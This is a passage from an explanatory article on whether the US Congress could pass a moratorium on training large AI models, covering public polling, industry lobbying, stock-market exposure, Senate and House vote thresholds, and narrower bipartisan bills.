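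Polls about a pause itself have found lower but still substantial support. In April 2023, soon after the open letter, the polling company YouGov asked more than 20,000 American adults about a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development, and 69% were in favour. The research group Rethink Priorities put a differently worded question to about 2,400 adults that month and found 51% in favour and 25% against. The gap suggests that many people had no firm view and responded to the wording. Both polls are more than three years old, and opinion could have moved either way since then, because hundreds of millions of people have started using chatbots and the attack on Hugging Face has made the dangers more concrete.

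Support for a six-month pause also does not show that people support the bills now in Congress. Pollsters would learn more if they asked about a ban on training models above today's largest size, told respondents that existing chatbots would keep working, and mentioned both the danger and the risk of losing ground to China. It would also help to ask whether the issue could change respondents' votes, because politicians can safely ignore a large majority that does not care very much.

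### Money and markets

The industry has spent heavily to influence Congress. Leading the Future, a group of political action committees opposed to strict AI rules, started in 2025 with more than $100 million from backers including Brockman and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. But the industry is divided. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Neither side's donors are asking for a ban on training, so a candidate who supports a ban may get little industry money.

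Representative Thomas Massie, a Kentucky Republican who is leaving Congress, doubts that the money on Anthropic's side is any better. He complains that technology executives write the laws that regulate them and fund the politicians who pass them, and does not think Congress "will ever bite the hand that feeds it". He may be too cynical, since the California and New York laws passed despite industry opposition. But those laws require companies to produce documents, and companies would presumably spend far more to defeat a law that threatened their next model.

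Many voters also own shares in these companies, often through a pension fund. At the end of 2025, seven large technology companies, most of them major investors in AI, made up about a third of the value of the S&P 500, the main American share index. If a moratorium made their shares fall by 30% and left all others unchanged, the index would fall by about:

0.33 × 0.30 ≈ 0.10, or 10%

The 30% is only an illustration, and a one-year ban at 10^26 FLOP might cause a much smaller fall. Slotkin's proposal would also stop new data centres and chip sales to China, which would hurt both AI developers and their suppliers. Any government considering a ban would have to expect some losses before seeing benefits, and officials can never prove that they prevented a catastrophe.

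### What passage would require

Democrats won the House and the Senate in the November 2026 midterm elections and will take control in January. Sanders said AI had become a major campaign issue across the country, but he has an obvious interest in saying so, and voters had many other reasons to choose a Democrat. Still, Johnson will no longer be able to keep a moratorium off the House floor, and Democrats will decide which bills the committees consider.

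Control of Congress alone would not give Democrats enough votes to make law. Under present Senate rules, most bills need the votes of 60 of the 100 senators to end debate. The president must then sign the bill, or two-thirds of both houses must vote to override a veto. The following figures assume that Democrats hold the smallest possible majorities, 218 seats in the House and 51 in the Senate, and that all their members and allied independents vote for a moratorium.

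| Step | Votes needed | Republican votes needed |
|---|---|---|
| Pass the House | 218 | 0 |
| End debate in the Senate | 60 | 9 |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 16 |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | 72 |

A larger Democratic majority would reduce the figures in the last column, but Democrats are not united. Representative George Whitesides, a California Democrat, is starting a House caucus on AI safety with Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, and Moran. Whitesides says the country does not have to choose between doing nothing and banning AI. He wants "smart, targeted solutions", which probably rules out a moratorium for now.

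A simple majority of the Senate could weaken the 60-vote rule by changing how the Senate applies its rules. It could also try to tax very large training runs instead of banning them, because budget reconciliation bills need only 51 votes. But a tax high enough to stop all such runs would raise almost no money, and Senate rules exclude measures from these bills if their effect on the budget is merely incidental. With either method, the president could still veto the bill. Trump's term runs until January 2029 and he still opposes strong regulation, so a moratorium before then would need his consent or the votes of many Republicans to override his veto.

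Trump could still consent to a ban. Supporters could attach a short one to a bill he wants, such as the annual defence bill, or he could change his mind after a serious accident or an agreement with Xi. If he asked for a ban, many Republicans would probably follow him, and it might quickly gain enough votes to pass.

### Whether narrower bills win wider support

The bills with Republican sponsors are milder, and none of them forbids a company from starting a training run. The proposals that would directly halt development or construction have no Republicans among their main sponsors. The compute laws in California and New York fit this pattern.

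A narrower ban would not necessarily do better. A bill can be narrow because it applies to few companies or because it requires little of them, and the bills in Congress differ mostly in what they require. Hawley's bill covers developers above 10^26 operations, fewer than the Sanders-Casar pause does, and it requires tests instead of a halt. Nobody has introduced a bill that would only forbid training runs above 10^26 operations for a year. Such a bill would avoid the permanent ban that Marcus opposes and the unclear list of traits that Reason criticises, and it would let people keep their existing models. Johnson's objection about China would still apply, as it would to any ban on the leading American companies.

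Milder proposals have not passed either. Hawley's bill has been in the Senate Commerce Committee since September 2025. In June 2026, the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* called the Obernolte–Trahan draft the best chance yet for significant federal action, but groups representing industry, civil society and labour all opposed it. Some safety advocates and Democrats dislike it because it would override state laws. A compromise that attracts Republicans can therefore lose people who already supported regulation.

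Casar's bill on self-improving AI may be a better test because, unlike the bipartisan bills so far, it would forbid something, and he hopes to find Republicans to support it. If he does, advocates of a one-year training ban would have some reason to try the same approach. Otherwise, the AI Kill Switch Act is probably the most that members of both parties will support for now, and any halt would depend on an official's decision about a particular system.
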